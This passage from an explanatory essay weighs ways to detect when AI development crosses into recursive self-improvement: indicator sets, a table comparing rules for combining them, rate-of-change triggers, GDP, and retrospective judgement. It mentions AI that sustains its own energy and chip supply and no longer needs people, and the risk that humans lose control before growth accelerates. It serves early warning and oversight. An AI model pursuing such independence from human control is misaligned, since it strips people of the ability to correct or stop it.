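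A set of indicators can track several parts of the process at once. Burtsev lists quantities to measure, including AI's effect on research productivity, the share of gains that reach the next system, the length of the development cycle and the transfer of improvements between companies. Toner recommends naming specific milestones and the change each would bring. For example, fully automated AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, while AI that could maintain its own energy and chip supply would no longer need people. This approach avoids arguments over one word, but it doesn't give a single answer, and people still need a rule for combining the indicators.

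The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose five indicators have independent errors, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real crossing.

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 41% | more than 99% |
| At least three | 1% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

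Requiring three of the five indicators works far better than relying on any one. But much of the improvement depends on assuming that their errors are independent. Indicators that use one company's data, or the same kinds of benchmark, could all be wrong at once.

A trigger based on the rate of change comes closest to measuring the feedback that the growth models describe. But it needs a scale with meaningful intervals and enough past data to establish the old rate, so it may respond late. A spending boom could also set it off without any self-improvement, and it would miss progress that was dangerously fast but steady. Economic growth would be a particularly risky rate to use. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could, and probably would, lose the ability to change the outcome well before world output accelerates.

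A judgement made afterwards can draw on the most evidence, including effects that nobody thought to measure in advance. Historians date the Industrial Revolution this way. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that people can meaningfully decide only in retrospect whether a system was AGI, because its effects depend on how they go on to use it. But a retrospective judgement leaves no chance to act on the crossing when it happens, and the essay itself calls for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. Hutter thinks a singularity may already be unavoidable, because political and market pressures make the research so hard to stop. If so, even a real threshold that people recognised at once could come too late to serve as a warning.
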